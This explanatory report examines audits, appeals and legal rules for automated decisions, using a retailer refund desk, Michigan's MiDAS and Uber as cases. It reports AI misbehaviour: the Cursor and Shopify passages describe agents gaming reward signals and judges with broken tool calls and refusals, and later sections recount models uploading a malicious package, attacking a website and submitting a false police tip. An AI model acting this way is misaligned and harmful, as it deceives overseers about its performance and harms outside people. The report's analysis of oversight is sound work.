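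The company intends to let high-confidence cases skip human review eventually, but the system's confidence doesn't yet reliably distinguish correct decisions from wrong ones. In a separate test of 139 cases, the system reported high confidence for 70 per cent of its correct decisions and 64 per cent of its wrong ones.

At Airbnb, 40 support workers labelled more than 5,000 cases during their normal work, which shortened the time between model updates from three months to weeks. Training on the company's older, offline labels had already raised the correctness score to 0.868, so the new labelling process accounts for a little under half of the gain. NVIDIA's team found the cause of 8.5 per cent of its 495 complaints and put the rest in a category called "other". Its rephrasing test used queries that a model had generated from four real examples.

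Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after automated tests. Its figures come from a live comparison of versions, which makes them stronger evidence than a test on stored cases. Users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But these figures are based on what users did, and a user may keep code that contains a fault.

Random audits of unreviewed decisions did not drive the changes in any of the five accounts. Some evidence supports each part of the refund desk's cycle, but nobody seems to have published the automated error rate before and after a complete cycle.

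### Tuning a system to its auditors

A system trained on audit results may learn to satisfy the auditors without making better decisions. For example, Cursor had left invalid tool calls out of its training data, so its agent learned to send a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the excess questions when the share of responses with edits fell sharply. They fixed both problems by changing how they calculated the reward.

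Shopify had the same problem even though it had prepared its judge carefully. It raised the judge's agreement with people from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.61, close to the 0.69 between people. A model trained on the judge's scores still learned to exploit it, for example by explaining why it couldn't help instead of attempting a difficult task. After Shopify corrected the judge and the automatic checks, the quality of whole conversations only matched what ordinary training on examples had already achieved. A judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers may therefore still fail on answers from a model that has learned to exploit it.

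Even without retraining, a team that tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score is also selecting for errors that the judge misses, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out. They cite a study in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when measured by one judge and by 13.1 points when measured by a judge from another model family. The same prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model.

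If auditors at the refund desk read the system's written reasons before they decide, they would reward persuasive reasons. The system could also learn to lower its automated error rate by giving difficult claims low scores, which sends them to staff. Sending them to staff may be right for some claims, but the retailer will notice the shift only if it tracks the share of claims decided automatically as well as the errors.

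Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions on sealed cases not used in development. The assessors should not know which version produced which answer, or how the judge scored it. A sealed set loses its value once its results guide revisions, so the retailer needs a steady supply of new sealed cases. It could hide 100 of each week's 350 audited claims from the people who change the system, while still counting them in the error rate. After 12 weeks it would have 1,200 sealed claims for one comparison between versions. It could then add them to the ordinary stored cases and start a new set.

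## Errors found after the decision took effect

A better prompt or a new data source prevents later errors, but it doesn't help customers whom the refund desk has already treated wrongly. The system makes about 140 wrong decisions each week. The random audit finds about seven of them, and the other 133 or so remain in effect.

A few hundred audits are enough to estimate an error rate, but the chance that any one customer's claim is audited depends on the share of claims checked. A customer whose claim is wrongly refused has a 5 per cent chance of an audit, and the retailer could raise that to 95 per cent only by auditing 95 per cent of refusals. Random audits therefore protect customers on average, because the retailer can learn from them when the system is too unreliable to keep running, but they miss most of the customers who were wrongly treated.

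### Correcting one error and searching for others

Suppose an auditor finds that the system refused a $60 refund on headphones because it misread the clause on opened packaging. The retailer can reverse the decision by paying the $60. It should also tell the customer that the refusal was a mistake, and correct any copy of the decision it sent elsewhere, for example to a bank handling a card dispute. If the customer paid an overdraft fee in the meantime, the $60 does not cover that loss, and the retailer has to decide whether to compensate for it.

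Errors in the customer's favour are more awkward to correct. The retailer could ask the kettle customer to return the $38, but the customer may have done nothing wrong and may have spent the money. Writing off the loss will often be better when the sum is small. A demand for repayment is also a new decision that can be wrong, so a person should check it before it goes out.

The retailer can then search the log for other claims that may have been wrongly refused for the same reason. Suppose the misread clause produces 27 wrong refusals a week, as the audit suggested, and the fault began with a new prompt ten weeks ago. Since then, the system has cited that clause in refusing 900 claims. Staff can decide all 900 again in 60 hours and find about 270 customers who should have been paid. The random audits over the same ten weeks would have found about 14 of them.

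Some causes are easier to search for than others. Payment and shipping records show exactly which customers received both a refund and a replacement. Forged photographs leave no mark in the log, so a search for them is only as accurate as the forgery detector the retailer runs on its stored pictures. About 20 of the weekly errors have no known common cause, so no search will find them.

Anthropic has carried out a much larger look-back search. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the search found models that had reached the open internet during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The same outside partner had built the tests in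 all four cases. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

### Why appeals do not replace audits

An appeal can reveal facts that no auditor would find in the log, because the customer knows what happened. But customers appeal only against decisions that hurt them. In the earlier example, the desk's 140 weekly errors were 80 wrong refusals and 60 wrong payments. Even if all 80 wrongly refused customers appealed, the retailer would learn nothing from those appeals about the 60 wrong payments.

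Many of the 80 customers will not appeal. Some never see the notice or miss the deadline, some assume the system was right, and some decide $60 is not worth an argument. If 20 appeal and the audit finds three of the other 60, 57 customers a week still go without money they were owed.

Appeal results are also a poor guide to the error rate, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. If 25 refused customers appeal and 20 of them win, the retailer has overturned 80 per cent of the refusals it reconsidered, even if only 8 per cent of all its refusals were wrong. A sudden rise in successful appeals is still worth investigating, as it may be the first sign of a fault.

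### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

Michigan built its automated unemployment system when it was short of money. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3 per cent after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). The $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), introduced in late 2013, decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) quotes a state report that described the system as designed to operate "without human intervention".

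MiDAS did so from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and reopened cases from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology. In some cases it approved and paid benefits, then withdrew the approval and demanded the money back as the proceeds of fraud. Innocent people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in this period, and that the state reviewed some of them and found 93 per cent of those wrong. According to the Associated Press (2017), the 93 per cent applies to cases the computer had decided. The agency has acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations, which at that error rate implies roughly 21,500 fully automated findings, or 32 a day.

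Auditors who checked ten random findings, about a third of a day's output, would probably have found nine to be wrong. So an audit this small could have stopped MiDAS in its first week. But it would have cleared only the people in the sample, and everyone else accused that week would have needed a look-back search.

Appeals had also given warning of the errors. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. The later review found a similar rate, but the match was partly luck, since people who appeal are rarely typical of everyone accused. Many of the accused never appealed. The state's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given people adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time.

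The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings in which staff had played some part, and Government Technology describes the error rate among these as lower but still significant. Their part may have been small, and they may have handled different kinds of case, so the lower rate does not show how much a careful reviewer would have helped. Errors in these findings may explain why Bridge Michigan gives a higher total of 40,000 people with valid claims whom the system accused of receiving improper payments.

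Correcting the errors took far longer than making the accusations. In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings (FOX 17, 2016). The state agreed to wider reforms in 2017 and to a $20 million settlement in 2022. According to the Ford School, by August 2024 the people affected had waited nearly nine years for that settlement.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

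The people harmed by an automated action may not know that it took place. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a test that required it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Claude filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about a killing.

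Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. The police had marked the tip as spam, which probably limited the harm. They still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, also stresses that the police heard nothing for months.

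This was a test and involved no confidence threshold, but the problem would be the same for any agent that acts on outside websites. The victim's family had no decision to appeal, and the police did not know that an AI had written the tip. A random audit of one action in twenty would have missed it 19 times out of 20. An audit of every form the agent submitted to an outside website would have been much more likely to find it. The same audit might also have found the second case Anthropic disclosed, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step.

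Speed matters more here than in the refund case, because the retailer can still pay a refund ten weeks late. If a detective had spent August following up the tip, the time would have been lost even if an apology had come in October. Anthropic afterwards suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Whether a later audit is enough in law

Most laws on automated decisions apply only if the decision seriously affects someone. They usually wouldn't cover a $38 refund, so whether to audit a sample of such claims is largely up to the retailer. For more serious decisions, a sample audit is not enough under any of the laws in the table. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

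| Law | When it applies | Is a sample audit enough? | What the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Now | No | Human review before the decision, or a legal exception with safeguards such as appeal to a person |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A–22D | Since 5 February 2026 | No | Human review before the decision, or notice and a right to human review afterwards |
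| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No | People who can monitor and override the system, stored logs and notice |
| California privacy regulations | From 1 January 2027 for systems already in use | No | Notice beforehand, and a right to opt out or to appeal to a person |
| State laws on health insurers | California since January 2025, other states later | Not for denials | A clinician's decision before the insurer denies care |

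### Article 22 and the Uber cases

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

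The article does not cover decisions with real human involvement, so its scope depends on what counts as real. In 2019, when the same article applied in Britain, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) called the quality of human review before the final decision "the key factor". Under European and British guidance summarised by LexBlog, reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and weigh the recommendation themselves. An audit after the decision comes too late to meet this test, even if it covers every case.

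Courts have treated decisions as automated even when a person was formally involved. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. A lower court had accepted in 2021 Uber's argument that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, but the appeal judges found the human involvement little more than symbolic. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to decide whether to grant credit. A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee confirm whatever the score implies.

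In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Some drivers temporarily lost access because software flagged them for possible fraud, for example after unnecessary detours. The authority says that software also permanently closed some accounts because of low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions in *Automated decisions* (2026).

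Uber disputes the decision and says it will appeal. It argues that the temporary suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent ones, and that drivers could challenge a suspension. The first and last points are the usual defence of reviewing decisions afterwards, that a mistake does little harm if someone soon corrects it. The authority rejected this defence because drivers lost their income as soon as the software suspended them. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the authority also found Uber in separate breach for not informing drivers about the automated decisions. The courts may reduce or overturn the fine, but for now a company that suspends accounts automatically would be unwise to rely only on being able to reverse the suspensions.

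### The United Kingdom's new rules

Britain has moved further towards reviewing automated decisions after they are made. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. These apply only to decisions made from 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the reform as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Some restrictions remain, notably on decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

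An organisation can now either give every significant decision meaningful human involvement, in which case the rules on automated decisions do not apply, or use automated decision-making (ADM) and provide the safeguards. Under the draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful only if a trained person with authority to change the outcome considers the relevant data before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not sufficient, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

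A confidence threshold therefore splits one process into two legal groups of decisions. Cases in the review queue may fall outside the rules on automated decisions if the reviewers assess them properly, but significant decisions in the automated tier do not, however high their confidence scores. Fixed rules are different. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, the ICO regards that as a human decision that the software merely applies.

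The same division can appear by accident. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, describes a manager who studies the candidates the software has marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. Only the green candidates get human involvement, so the rejections of the red ones are automated. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to thought they were using their tools only to support decisions.

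On the second route, the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and give them human review and a way to contest the outcome. Sample audits do not meet this requirement either. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that the person affected must be able to start the review, whereas in an audit the organisation chooses whom to check. The organisation must normally act on a request within a month, with up to two more months for complex cases. Its explanation must cover the particular decision, which would have helped the people in Michigan who did not know why the state had accused them.

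Audits are still useful here. The ICO advises organisations to track how often reviewers change challenged decisions, because frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. According to Mondaq, the ICO also expects employers that automate recruitment to test regularly for bias.

All of this guidance is provisional. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to the government notice *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still lists the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

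### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The main duty, which the European Commission's *Article 14* summarises, is to ensure that people can monitor, interpret and override the system while it operates. The act does not generally require them to approve each decision, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must usually verify a match before anyone acts on it.

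A sample audit could help an organisation with the monitoring, but it would not by itself let anyone override the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must also inform the individuals affected and assign competent people to oversee the systems. They must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, so the six months mentioned earlier is only a minimum. That would be too short for a system like MiDAS, which ran unchecked for 22 months. With only six months of retention, most of the records could have been gone by the time the state began a look-back search.

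These duties do not apply yet. The amending law published on EUR-Lex postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies are meant to follow were delayed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A European benefits office with an existing AI system could therefore have more than three years left to comply.

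### California and the health insurers

California's privacy regulations, adopted in 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. They don't apply if a person who understands the system's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. Otherwise, the business must notify people before using the technology, explain the decision on request and generally let people opt out. It often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal afterwards to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

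California is stricter about health insurance. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity and requires a physician or another qualified health professional to make that decision. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have since passed laws with similar aims but different wording. Nebraska's, for example, prohibits using AI as the sole basis for a denial. An insurer can't satisfy these laws by auditing its denials, even all of them, after patients have gone without treatment. The laws don't restrict approvals, so insurers can still use software to speed those up.

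### Should more decisions wait for a person?

The case for stricter review before decisions take effect rests on the harm people suffer before a mistake is corrected. An Uber driver who loses their account cannot earn, and a family that loses its benefits may be unable to pay the rent. Paying them later does not fully undo the harm, and a right of appeal leaves the work of challenging the decision to people who have just lost their income. To use that right, they must also receive a notice they can understand.

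When severe decisions are rare, reviewing them before they take effect requires little staff time. Uber reported that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Reviewing each case beforehand for an hour would have taken 126 hours. Michigan made 21,500 automated fraud findings, which three or four full-time employees could have reviewed over the 22 months at half an hour each.

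There are better objections to requiring human review before a decision takes effect. People who approve hundreds of similar decisions soon stop reading them, so a law that requires a human reviewer can result in officials signing decisions they haven't read. The ICO's impact assessment for its draft guidance (ICO, 2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Prior review also delays correct decisions. If Michigan had made every applicant wait for an official, people with valid claims would have received their benefits later.

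Much of this conflict disappears if prior review covers only decisions against the person, as the insurance laws do. At the refund desk, reviewing the 1,000 automatic refusals each week would take 67 hours and cost $4,000. If staff got 2 per cent of them wrong, mistakes would fall from 80 to 20, saving about $18,000 at $300 per wrong refusal. Reviewing the 6,000 automatic payments would cost $24,000 to prevent errors worth at most $4,800, and would make 5,940 customers wait for money they were owed. The retailer would do better to audit a sample of the payments and have a person decide the cases the system would refuse, ideally before seeing its answer.
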